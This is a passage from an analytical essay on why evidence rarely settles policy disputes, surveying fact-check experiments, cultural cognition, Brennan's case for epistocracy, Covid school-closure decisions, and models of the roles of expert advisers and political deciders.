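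This result makes sense, because someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still think a carbon tax costs too much. But the study tested one short message, and its participants were online volunteers, about two-thirds of whom had university degrees.

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, tested corrections during the 2016 American election. Two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, read articles about a speech in which Donald Trump suggested that crime was soaring. Some versions included official figures showing a long fall in violent crime. In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters rated the change in crime on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a large rise. Their average was 4.17 without the figures and 3.31 with them. Even when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman attacking the figures, the average was about 3.6.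 But Trump's supporters liked him as much as before, and thought the article that corrected him was less fair.

The same researchers asked other people to watch a presidential debate and then corrected what Trump had said about jobs in Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' beliefs again became more accurate, but five days later just as many of them planned to vote for him.

These results are evidence against an older fear that correcting people makes them believe their mistakes more strongly. Brendan Nyhan himself had reported this "backfire effect" in 2010, but later researchers tested corrections on 52 issues and didn't find it on any of them. The results are weaker evidence about whether voters are reasonable, because someone who supports Trump for his views on abortion or taxes has no particular reason to change sides over a crime statistic.

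### When facts do change policy views

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested whether any information could change views on tax and welfare, using facts they expected to be persuasive. They recruited about 3,700 Americans online and showed half of them where their household stood in the income distribution and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in growth since 1980. They also told this group that growth had been fast in periods when top tax rates were high, and that only the richest 0.1% of estates pay estate tax.

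| | Without the information | With the information | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say inequality is a "very serious" problem | 29% | 39% | 29 points |
| Preferred tax rate on the richest 1% | 30.2% | 31.1% | 10 points |
| Want a higher minimum wage | 69% | 72% | 33 points |
| Want a higher estate tax | 17% | 53% | 17 points |

The information made people much more worried about inequality but hardly changed the taxes they wanted. The researchers think distrust was part of the reason, because only 16% of people without the information said they trusted the government, and the information lowered that by 3 points. In a later experiment, reminding people of things like the Wall Street bailout lowered both their trust and their support for most programmes to help the poor.

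Information did raise support for the estate tax, and the effect was just as large a month later. Many people had greatly overestimated how many families pay the tax, and may have opposed it partly because they expected their own family to pay. Part of the effect came from emotive presentation, though, since a plainer version raised support by half while the original tripled it. People who saw the information were also about twice as likely to abandon the survey (20% against 9%), and if those who disliked it were the ones who left, the estimated effects are too large.

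In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens had also found that specific facts can change policy preferences. Some respondents in a national survey heard that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget. Those who heard about crime were less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those who heard about aid were less supportive of cutting it, than people who hadn't heard these facts. The effect was greatest among those who already knew the most about politics.

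These findings suggest that a fact changes people's views on a policy when it corrects a premise they were relying on. Someone who wants to cut foreign aid because they think it takes up much of the budget loses that reason once they learn that it doesn't. But it's hard to know in advance which premises people rely on. In seven experiments over 11 years, Daniel Hopkins and colleagues corrected Americans' estimates of how many immigrants there are. Participants' views on immigration barely changed, though one might expect opposition to immigration to depend partly on those estimates.

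Appeals to values don't do much better. In a 2024 study, a team led by Madalina Vlasceanu tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change with about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, but by only 2.6%.

### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that evidence fails to unite people because they tend to judge facts about risks in whatever way fits their own group's values. He called this tendency *cultural cognition*. Kahan sorted Americans by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they put individuals or communities first. He reasoned that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. It can therefore be in people's interest to believe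 what those around them believe.

In a survey of about 1,500 Americans published in 2012, Kahan and his colleagues found that people who understood science better were more divided over climate change, whereas we would expect them to be less divided if the problem were ignorance. Those who knew more science were more worried if they favoured equality and community, but slightly less worried if they favoured hierarchy and individualism.

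He and his colleagues then gave about 1,100 people a table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The 223 makes the cream look good, but only 75% of the people who used it improved, against 84% of those who didn't. Other people saw the same four numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns, with the numbers counting cities where crime fell or rose instead of patients. The researchers swapped the labels for some participants, so the right answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes didn't. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream. On guns, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and they were more divided than people who were bad with numbers.

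Later researchers have challenged this work. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported in 2023 that, in a large representative sample of Americans, people who were better with numbers were no more prone to political bias. The 27-country test also fits poorly with a strong version of Kahan's theory, because people on the right moved towards the scientific consensus at least as much as people on the left. (They had started further from it.)

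James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for biased reasoning would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but trusted different sources. A conservative who trusts a business newspaper more than the United Nations will give less weight to a United Nations report, and may be mistaken without being biased. Such a person could change their mind if someone they trusted told them the same thing.

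Kahan's theory is therefore too strong as an account of how people take in a single fact. The evidence better supports his doubt that messages about the scientific consensus would do much for climate policy, since Većkalov and colleagues found that such messages had almost no effect on support for public action.

### Better method

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette thinks writers like Sarewitz give up on science too soon. She agrees that exposing the values and vested interests behind research helps, but argues that people overrate this and neglect flaws in methods that scientists could correct.

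Shrader-Frechette's example is the dispute over small doses of radiation. Scientists agree that large doses cause cancer. At low doses, some think the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero. Others think there is a safe threshold, and a few think that a little radiation is good for people. Although the nuclear industry would save money if there were a threshold, she argues that the dispute is not just political, and that better rules on matters such as discarding data, pooling groups and handling effects too small to measure could resolve much of it.

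Pooling data from different groups can hide an effect. Suppose a small dose of radiation raises the number of cancers among 1,000 children from 10 to 20, while 9,000 adults in the same study happen to have 10 fewer cancers than expected. A researcher who combines the two groups will find no effect. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could agree to report children separately.

Studies can also be too small to reveal a slight risk, as with the dioxin rats. If a researcher finds no extra cancers in such a study and concludes that the dose was harmless, they have made a reasoning error, whatever their politics.

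Sarewitz thought that removing poor research would make little difference to these disputes. Shrader-Frechette is more convincing where the dispute is about how risk changes with dose. In 2023, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with radiation dose even at low doses, which is evidence against a threshold. But the policy dispute has continued. In May 2025 President Trump, who wanted more reactors built faster, ordered American regulators to reconsider their reliance on the view that no dose is safe. Even if everyone accepted that view, regulators would still have to decide how much a power company should spend to prevent one cancer.

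### Disputes that narrowed

Some of the disputes Sarewitz described in 2004 have since narrowed. Thermometers then showed the Earth's surface warming quickly, while satellites seemed to show the air above it warming much less, and people who doubted global warming relied on the difference. In 2005 researchers found an error in one team's correction for the drift of its satellites, and a year later a US government report said the conflict over global averages was gone. Sarewitz also noted that the official range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 1.5 to 4.5°C, hadn't changed in over twenty years. The IPCC narrowed it in 2021.

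He had predicted that settling the satellite question "would not really solve anything", and he was largely right about policy. Many who had doubted the warming then argued about how much harm it does and what it would cost to stop. That was still some progress, because the argument moved closer to what people disagree about.

Evidence has done more to reduce disagreement when it showed that a policy was less of a burden than its opponents feared, as with the substitutes for CFCs. In early 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a charge for driving into the city centre, which most residents had opposed. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, just over half the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and about five years later roughly two-thirds supported it. Some of that support probably came from people getting used to paying rather than from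 the traffic figures. Several neighbouring towns also held votes in September 2006, and most people there, who would pay the charge without living on the quieter streets, voted against it.

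## The case for giving experts more authority

If evidence seldom changes voters' minds about a policy, a country could give more power to people who already know the evidence. In an *epistocracy*, political power depends on knowledge, so better-informed people might have extra votes or vetoes. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* traces the idea to Plato's *Republic* and the word to David Estlund, an American philosopher who coined it in 2003 but opposes epistocracy. In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each. Britain had a mild version until 1948, when Parliament stopped graduates of certain universities from voting for a university MP as well as a local one.

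Most people who want experts to have more say would not change voting rights, but the argument for changing them is the most fully developed.

### A right to competent voters

The American philosopher Jason Brennan made that argument in his 2011 paper "The Right to a Competent Electorate" and his 2016 book *Against Democracy*.

1. When people make high-stakes decisions and impose them on others by force, those others have a right that competent people make the decisions in a competent way.
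2. Voters make decisions of this kind.
3. Many voters know little about politics or reason badly about it.
4. So giving everyone an equal vote violates the rights of the people who have to live with the result.
5. If better-informed people had more power, they would violate that right less and would probably choose better policies.
6. So, if premise 5 holds up in practice, a country should prefer epistocracy to democracy.

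Brennan defends premise 1 by comparing voters with jurors. Jurors who sleep through a trial, or convict a man because they dislike his race, wrong him even if he happens to be guilty. For premise 3 he cites surveys. In one from the 2000 American presidential election, about 57% of Americans knew that Al Gore favoured more government spending than George W. Bush, but well under half knew that Gore was more supportive of abortion rights or of environmental regulation. Voters have little reason to find out, because a single vote almost never decides an election.

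The comparison between voters and jurors works well for negligence but less well for the weight people give to competing values. Jurors apply a law that legislators have written, so the value judgment has already been made for them and they need only get the facts right. Voters must also choose between values. A judge could tell whether Ruth or Owen had been dozing in the jury box, but not which of them gives the right weight to a driver's time.

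The philosopher Julian Reiss, then at Durham University, attacked most of the other premises in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts* (2019). He thinks voters may sensibly learn only what they need to choose a candidate, so that what they don't know doesn't matter. Someone who cares most about abortion can check where the candidates stand on it, vote accordingly and never learn their views on spending. Reiss cites a study of five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988, in which about 75% of voters chose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. That is a fairly good result, but the remaining quarter could easily swing an election if most of them erred in the same direction.

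### Economists and everyone else

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has the best evidence that they do. In an essay for the Mercatus Center, he described a 1996 survey in which 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 professional economists answered the same questions. Eighteen of the questions were about how much a supposed problem was holding back the economy. Caplan scored the answers 2 for a major problem, 1 for a minor one and 0 for no problem, then averaged them.

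| Supposed problem | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |

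The two groups agreed about saving and training but disagreed widely about most of the other questions. In *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, published on Bet On It, Caplan reports a correlation of 0.30 between their scores across all 18 questions, where 1 would mean that they ranked the problems in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

Economists are well paid and rarely lose their jobs to foreign competition, so self-interest might explain why they disagree with the public. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, tested this and rejected it as the whole explanation. When he also allowed for economists' politics, the disagreement if anything grew slightly. He concluded that the public makes systematic mistakes. It underrates markets and trade with foreigners, thinks that saving labour does harm, and believes that conditions are always getting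 worse. Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* accepts that these are errors but suggests that many come from ignorance rather than bias. If so, teaching people economics could correct them.

A later comparison is less encouraging for teachers. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Sapienza and Zingales put 19 questions to a panel of leading economists and a sample of the public. According to an article from the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was widest where the economists were most united, and telling people what economists thought hardly changed their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that ordinary people doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. Such doubt can be reasonable. A factory worker who expects to lose her job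 to a trade deal and get nothing in return can understand the deal well and still deny that it benefits the country.

The public was wrong about foreign aid, because aid is a small part of the federal budget. Its view of jobs going overseas looks less wrong now than it did in 1996. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other economists estimated that the United States lost at least 2 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011, and the towns that lost them were slow to recover.

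Reiss doubts that social scientists have much settled knowledge to offer. Brennan wrote that "no economically literate person now advocates price controls", but many economists support a minimum wage, which is a price control. David Card and Alan Krueger found no loss of jobs when New Jersey raised its minimum wage, while David Neumark and William Wascher reviewed the later research and concluded that minimum wages reduce work for the low-skilled. Brennan also claimed that immigration restrictions cost the world about 100% of its output. The survey of research behind this figure gives a range of 50% to 150%, and Reiss points out that it draws on only four models, two of which assume that migrants are inherently as productive as everyone else.

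Reiss distinguishes "feeble" facts, which hold for one place, period and way of measuring, from "robust" facts, which still hold when those things change. That free trade made Victorian England richer is a feeble fact. Portugal, by some accounts, lost a promising textile industry by trading freely with England, so a minister in modern Turkey needs to know whether her country is more like England or Portugal. Reiss goes too far when he says that all social scientific knowledge is controversial, because nobody disputes the size of the foreign aid budget. His point holds better for the large claims that would decide policies, which an epistocrat would want to use.

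He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions over 20 years from 284 professors, officials, journalists and other experts. The predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extend past trends. Brennan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions, and that the amateurs he compared with the experts were Berkeley students, who are not typical voters. Reiss answers that using students makes the test fairer, because both groups were clever and differed mainly in knowledge, which is supposed to be the basis of epistocracy.

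Tetlock's later work, which Reiss doesn't discuss, shows that some people do judge political facts better than others. In forecasting tournaments held for the American intelligence agencies from 2011, he and his colleagues found that some volunteers predicted events much better than others year after year. But many of the better forecasters had no special credentials, so a law that gave extra votes to people with doctorates would have missed them.

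### Who made you boss?

Even if Brennan could identify the people who know best, Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) would still apply. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to rule. For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what you ought to eat but has no right to put you on a diet.

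Brennan agrees that being clever does not give anyone the right to rule. In a passage reprinted by the economics website Econlib (2011), he adds that nobody may force him to listen to a Celine Dion album, even with "indisputable proof" that he would love it. But he says his case needs only an "anti-authority" claim, that people who are ignorant or unreasonable about politics should not have authority over others.

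This is ingenious, but some people would still rule others. If the least informed quarter of adults lost their votes, the other three-quarters would go on making laws for everyone, each with more power than before. Taking a licence from a dangerous driver is different, because the remaining drivers don't get to choose where he lives or how much tax he pays. Those who kept their votes would need a justification for ruling those who lost them, and Brennan has said that knowing more is not enough.

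Estlund adds that people can reasonably dispute any particular test of competence. The people who pass it will probably be richer and whiter than average, and may share blind spots that no one has noticed. Their values may also differ from the public's. In Britain, More in Common's *Britain Talks Trust in Science* sorts people into seven groups by outlook, and 65% of the scientists it polled fell into the two most left-leaning groups, which contain about a third of the public. The sample of scientists was small, but few people would expect a larger one to match the country. Those who write the test may also abuse it, as officials in the American South did with the literacy tests they used to stop Black people from voting until Congress intervened in 1965.

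Brennan's best reply is that critics compare an epistocracy full of abuses with a democracy free of them. He also proposes a system that excludes no one. Everybody votes, answers a short quiz on basic political facts, and states their age, sex, race and income. Statisticians then estimate how the country would have voted if people of every background had got full marks, and that estimate decides the result. The estimate still reflects any difference in interests between rich and poor people, and corrects only for ignorance.

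The proposal would combine everyone's values with the best-informed people's facts only if knowledge were the sole difference between people who pass the quiz and people who don't. Brennan himself cites work by the political scientist Scott Althaus, which found that better-informed Americans are more likely to support abortion rights than less informed people of the same background, so the statisticians would move the result towards legal abortion. But knowing which party controls the Senate has no bearing on whether an embryo has moral status. People who follow politics closely probably differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how religious they are, and the calculation would attribute the effects of those differences to knowledge.

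### When everyone wants the same thing

A more modest argument leaves democracy as it is. Nearly everyone wants safe streets, good schools and a growing economy, so perhaps voters have already settled the goals and only the technical work remains. An essay published in The Philosophers' Magazine during the Covid-19 pandemic illustrates the idea with a driver heading for a hotel. At a crossroads her passenger, who knows the area, shouts "turn left". It would be very odd for the driver to reply that this is her car and the passenger should stick to the facts. Both know where she wants to go, so "turn left" is perfectly good advice.

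The essay then gives two reasons why a pandemic is unlike the drive. First, the driver has one goal, whereas a government in a pandemic also cares about jobs, schooling, other medical care and people's freedom to see loved ones. Second, the passenger is sure of the way. If the passenger is a stranger too, night is falling and there are wolves nearby, the driver has to ask how sure her friend is and how bad a wrong turn would be. Reiss similarly contrasts political judgement with that of a pilot or a plumber, whose customers agree on an overriding goal and whose methods people understand well.

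People who share a list of goals can still rank them very differently. If the goals were settled, economists should disagree about a policy mainly because they expect different effects. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading American universities. They asked for opinions on policies, numerical estimates of the relevant effects, and views on values such as the balance between efficiency and equality. These specialists know as much about the technical questions as anyone, but they still disagreed about policy, and their positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

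The same survey also partly supports the other side. The economists gave widely varying estimates and were overconfident in them, so better research could have brought some of the estimates closer together.

### Discipline for politicians

Critics of the slogan "follow the science" usually treat it as a muddle or a trick. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Settled by "Scientism"* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who calls scientism "an attempt to shut down political debates" by turning questions of value into questions for experts. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the slogan a more generous reading, although it rejects it in the end. Suppose a country has decided to stop an epidemic. Scientists warn that opening the pubs will bring a second wave, but pub owners with friends in government want to open them. Someone who tells ministers to follow the science may mean that they should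 stick to their announced goal even if that upsets a powerful lobby. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that a great loss of life from climate change would be terrible, and Greta Thunberg may only be asking politicians to act on that belief.

Supporters of this argument accept Hume's law and the need for a value premise, but they don't trust ministers to act on the premise that everyone accepts.

Many countries already deal with one such temptation by taking a decision away from ministers. Lower interest rates make people feel better off for a while, so a government that controls the rates will want to cut them before an election. In 1971 and 1972 President Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, to do this, and inflation later soared. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich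 countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had had lower inflation, with no clear cost in growth or jobs. (Countries that hate inflation may also be the ones that create independent banks, which would explain part of the pattern.)

The Chancellor sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and anyone can check whether the Bank has met it. The Bank's experts still make some value judgements. When inflation passed 11% in 2022, they had to decide how fast to bring it down, knowing that a quicker fall would put more people out of work. Voters seem to tolerate this because the target is clear and Parliament could take the power back.

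A pandemic has no equivalent of the 2%. A government could tell its scientists to keep deaths below a certain number, but it would have to say how many months of lost school and how many closed businesses it would accept in return, and nobody knew those numbers in advance. Ministers who ignore advice may be weighing things differently, not just looking after themselves. On 21 September 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the British government's main panel of scientists, put a short lockdown first on a list of measures to consider at once. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a lockdown for England on 31 October, when cases were far higher. He feared for the economy, but it is hard to know how much he was concerned for people's livelihoods and how much for his party's supporters. The delay probably led to a longer lockdown than the one SAGE had suggested, which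 makes it a good example for people who want more discipline.

March 2020 is a weaker example, because scientists with full control might not have acted much sooner than Johnson did. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry accepted in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. But as late as 13 March, the government's scientific advisers on SAGE were unanimous that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak.

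### Schools in the spring of 2020

Governments deciding whether to close schools in March 2020 had much the same evidence. They knew that closures slow the spread of flu, and the World Health Organization had reported that people under 19 made up only 2.4% of Covid-19 cases in China. Nobody knew how readily children passed the virus on. Yet advisers and ministers in neighbouring countries reached different conclusions.

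| | What the main advisers recommended | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | No closure of all schools | Announced on 11 March that all schools would close |
| England | SAGE advised on 18 March closing schools nationally as soon as practicable | Announced the closure that day |
| Sweden | The Public Health Agency advised keeping schools open for under-16s and teaching older pupils remotely | Followed the advice |

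Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, told the country that she was acting on the authorities' recommendation. A review for the Danish parliament later concluded that the lockdown was a political decision and that the health authority had not asked for one so broad. Frederiksen's reason for going further, that she would rather act too soon than regret waiting, was defensible. Frederiksen could have presented it as her own judgement about which mistake would be worse, like Ruth's about the tap water.

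Sweden came closer than almost any other country to letting experts decide its response to Covid-19. Swedish ministers traditionally leave public agencies to run their own affairs, and the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the policy. He and his colleagues thought that closing schools would harm children and keep nurses at home with their own children, for an uncertain benefit.

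Jonas Vlachos and colleagues (2021) later measured some effects of Sweden's choice by comparing the families and teachers of pupils just under 16, whose schools stayed open, with those of pupils just over 16, who studied at home. Parents of the younger pupils were only slightly more likely to catch the virus, but their teachers were about twice as likely to catch it as teachers who worked remotely. Other researchers found no fall in the reading scores of Swedish primary school children. So Sweden protected children's schooling at some risk to teachers, and a government that knew all this in advance would still have had to decide whether that was fair.

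Comparing deaths doesn't settle it either. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had lost about five times as many people per head to the virus as Denmark, but the two countries also differed in their rules on gatherings and in how badly their care homes were hit. Over 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess deaths were among the lowest in Europe. The commission that examined the Swedish response reported in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the country should have acted earlier and more firmly. It also criticised the government for depending too heavily on one agency's assessments.

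If every government had done whatever its scientists said in March 2020, England would have closed its schools and Sweden would have kept its schools for younger children open. The advisers in both countries were competent, but they had different hunches about what the missing evidence would show and probably different views about what children were owed. Voters had not chosen the advisers in either country.

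### Moral experts

All the replies so far assume that nobody is an expert on values. The philosopher Peter Singer challenged this in *Moral Experts* (1972). Earlier philosophers, such as C. D. Broad, had thought that telling people what to do was no part of a moral philosopher's job, because philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that acting well takes more than information. People also have to find the relevant facts, combine them with a moral view they have thought through, and watch for bias in their own favour. He argued that moral philosophers know the standard arguments, have practice in spotting bad ones and, unlike most people, have time to think about such questions all day. He said it would be surprising if they didn't reach sound conclusions more often than others.

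Judith Jarvis Thomson showed many people that "the fetus is a person" doesn't by itself prove "abortion is wrong", which most of them had never noticed.

However, moral experts are very hard to recognise. Someone who knows nothing about pipes can judge a plumber by whether the tap stops dripping. But voters can't check whether someone usually gives the right weight to a life unless they already know the right weight. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem, and it also applies to Sam Harris's hope that scientists of well-being could advise on morality.

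The case would be stronger if the experts agreed, but Singer has argued that even killing a newborn is not as wrong as killing an adult, while Don Marquis, who had the same kind of training, thought abortion seriously wrong. Training may not remove ordinary biases either. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as everyone else's, and specialists in ethics were no less affected.

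A philosopher can still show people that their argument is invalid or that their principle has a consequence they reject. Anyone who follows the reasoning is persuaded, so the philosopher doesn't need authority over them. A moral expert would need authority only over people who remain unconvinced, and Estlund's question about who made the expert boss applies to those people.

### What the public wants

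People who would rather have scientists in charge than politicians can point to opinion polls. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults in October 2025. In that survey, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests, compared with 27% for elected officials. The figure for scientists was 87% in April 2020, and most of the fall has been among Republicans. In the 2025 survey, 65% of Republicans had that much confidence in scientists, compared with 90% of Democrats.

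People can trust scientists' motives without wanting them to decide policy. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports the results of an October 2024 Pew survey of 9,593 adults. It found that 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in debates about policy on scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of the debates. Only 43% thought that scientists usually make better policy decisions on these issues than other people do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted scientists to have an active role, while 64% of Republicans wanted them to stay out.

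Pew's respondents were less attached to democracy than those answers suggest. When asked whether public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy on scientific issues, 51% said no, on the grounds that the issues are too complex for the average person. Brennan would agree with them. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to hold this view (59% against 44%), so support for giving power to experts seems to depend partly on whether people think the experts are on their side.

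Using research to make policy is much less divisive than giving researchers power. Verasight's *A majority say policy decisions should be guided by scientific research* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 Americans in which 62% agreed that policymakers should use research findings and only 10% disagreed. University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* describes a study in 68 countries, which found that most people in most countries have fairly high trust in scientists and want them to be active in public life. About half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy.

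In Britain, the Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science surveyed 4,262 adults in May 2026. According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, and only 5% at three or lower. High trust was lower for climate scientists (54%), scientists who work in government (42%) and those in private companies (34%). People may distrust the government and not its scientists. But if working for ministers lowers trust in scientists, making the decisions themselves might lower it further. When the pollsters asked what would make people more trusting, 45% chose scientists correcting misinformation, 31% chose explaining what is uncertain, and only 19% chose advising policymakers.

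Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) reports research concluding that trust depends less on whether people think scientists know their subject than on whether they feel scientists are on the side of people like them. The share who felt scientists were on their side was 71% among Green supporters, 60% among Labour's, 50% among the Conservatives' and 32% among Reform UK's. The gap was wider for climate scientists, in whom 84% of Green supporters and 19% of Reform's reported high trust. If a British government gave climate scientists power over energy policy, Reform's voters would probably see it as a win for the Greens, and testing the scientists' competence would not reassure them.

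## Ways of dividing the work between advisers and deciders

Most governments leave decisions to politicians and officials and ask experts for advice, so they need some rule about where the advice should stop. The table lists the main arrangements, who supplies the facts and who decides how much each value counts in each one, and how each tends to fail.

| Arrangement | Facts | Weights | Usual failure |
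|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, then risk management | Agency scientists | Agency heads, within the law | Scientists make value choices before the agency head sees the results |
| Honest broker | Expert bodies | Whoever picks from the options | The broker leaves an option out |
| Open partisans | Experts on each side | The same experts, then bargaining | The richer side hires more experts |
| "If" premises and policy packages | Advisers | Politicians | Advisers offer too few packages, or too many |
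| The IPCC's climate reports | Researchers | Governments | Governments remove awkward findings |
| A published price for health | Analysts and committees | Ministers and public surveys | Ministers change the price without admitting what it costs |
| Citizens' assembly | Invited experts | Randomly chosen citizens, then voters | Politicians ignore or rewrite the proposals |

### Assessing a risk and managing it

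In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which carries out studies for the American government, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The committee distinguished *risk assessment*, which means working out how much harm something does, from *risk management*, which means deciding what to do about it. It divided assessment into four steps. For a chemical in drinking water, they would be:

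1. Hazard identification: does the chemical cause cancer?
2. Dose-response assessment: how much cancer does each dose cause?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the chemical do people drink?
4. Risk characterisation: how many extra cancers should the country expect?

Suppose the assessors find that drinking the water adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and that 3 million people drink it. They report 30 extra cancers. The managers then ask what removing the chemical would cost and whether preventing 30 cancers is worth that much.

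The EPA's head had resigned that March amid accusations of political interference, and her successor, William Ruckelshaus, adopted the distinction to restore confidence in the agency's science. He also knew how managers could abuse it, and compared risk data to a captured spy, who will tell you anything if you torture him for long enough.

The committee advised against putting scientific assessors and officials in separate organisations, because officials have to tell assessors what information they need. It also recognised that the evidence can't settle some questions assessors face, such as whether to count benign tumours in rats, and proposed that agencies write down in advance how to answer them. With a written rule, agencies at least treat every chemical alike, whoever manufactures it. But somebody still has to decide how cautious the rule should be, which is the problem of inductive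 risk again.

Critics object mainly to doing the two jobs in a strict order. Hicks (2015), in *Against ‘Science-Based Policy’*, argues that the phrase "science-based" suggests that researchers first establish the facts and officials then build a policy on them. The philosopher Bryan Norton called this the "serial" view and blamed it for much of what goes wrong in environmental policy. Researchers can't know what to measure until somebody has said what matters. Saying what matters is easy with toxic chemicals, because nearly everyone cares about deaths and cancers. In farming, people agree that yields matter but disagree about small family farms and traditional ways of life. Researchers who measure only yields and profits leave one side's concerns out of the evidence.

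Hicks is right about the order, but this doesn't show that scientists and officials have the same job. Officials can say what matters, scientists can measure it, and officials can ask new questions once they see the results. Later National Research Council committees recommended something similar. In 1996 one advised agencies to involve the people affected from the start, and in 2009 another advised them to begin by listing possible remedies, so that assessors would study how the remedies differ.

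### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke asked what individual scientists should do, and described four roles. In a dispute like Ruth and Owen's, they would look like this:

- A *pure scientist* studies braking distances out of curiosity and takes no interest in who uses the results.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from officials, such as how many deaths the lower limit would prevent.
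- An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, for example by urging the region to adopt the lower limit.
- An *honest broker* tries to widen the choice, for example by setting out the costs and effects of the lower limit, speed cameras and safer crossings.

Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist. In his University of Colorado podcast, he imagined one alone on a desert island with a billion dollars and no internet. He thinks arbiters are useful when people share values and the evidence is fairly certain, as in his tornado example. In other cases, he thinks scientists should choose between advocacy and honest brokering.

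He accepts open advocacy but objects to *stealth advocacy*, in which scientists present their own preferences as what the science requires. His example is the claim that the IPCC says the world must halve its emissions by 2030. This leaves out the condition that the cut is needed if the world wants a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, a target governments chose in political negotiations.

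Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists flights and prices and doesn't tell anyone where to go. But the people who run the website have to decide which hotels to put at the top of the page, and few users look at the bottom. An honest broker also has to leave out most of the possible options. Nobody advising Ruth and Owen's region would list a ban on cars, for example, and leaving it out is partly a judgement about what people would accept.

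Taylor Dotson prefers open partisans to honest brokers. Dotson draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought no expert has the time, information or neutral viewpoint needed to identify the correct policy, and who proposed "thoughtful partisanship" instead. Thoughtful partisans admit that their work serves some people's interests more than others', but unlike Pielke's advocates they look for something their opponents could accept. For example, a researcher who wants people to eat less meat could stop telling them that the planet depends on it and work on making plant protein cheaper. Dotson adds that honest brokers can seem feeble when politics is badly polarised, because they have to keep their distance from everyone.

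Partisan scientists could serve the public well if every side had some, but a chemical company can afford more toxicologists than the people who live beside its factory can. The toxics institute in Massachusetts that Dotson admires avoids this problem because the state runs it, not the firms. Science could also lose some of its audience if scientists were partisan, since most Republicans in the 2024 Pew survey wanted scientists to stay out of policy debates.

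### Goals as "if" premises

Martin Carrier thinks scientists can give useful advice without taking sides, because they can *presuppose* a goal without *promoting* it. An adviser who says "the country should put health first" promotes a goal, while one who says "if the country puts health first, it should close the bars" only presupposes it. Ministers can also commission advice on how to reach a goal they have chosen. In both conditional and commissioned advice, the value premise is visible, and the scientist does not have to believe it.

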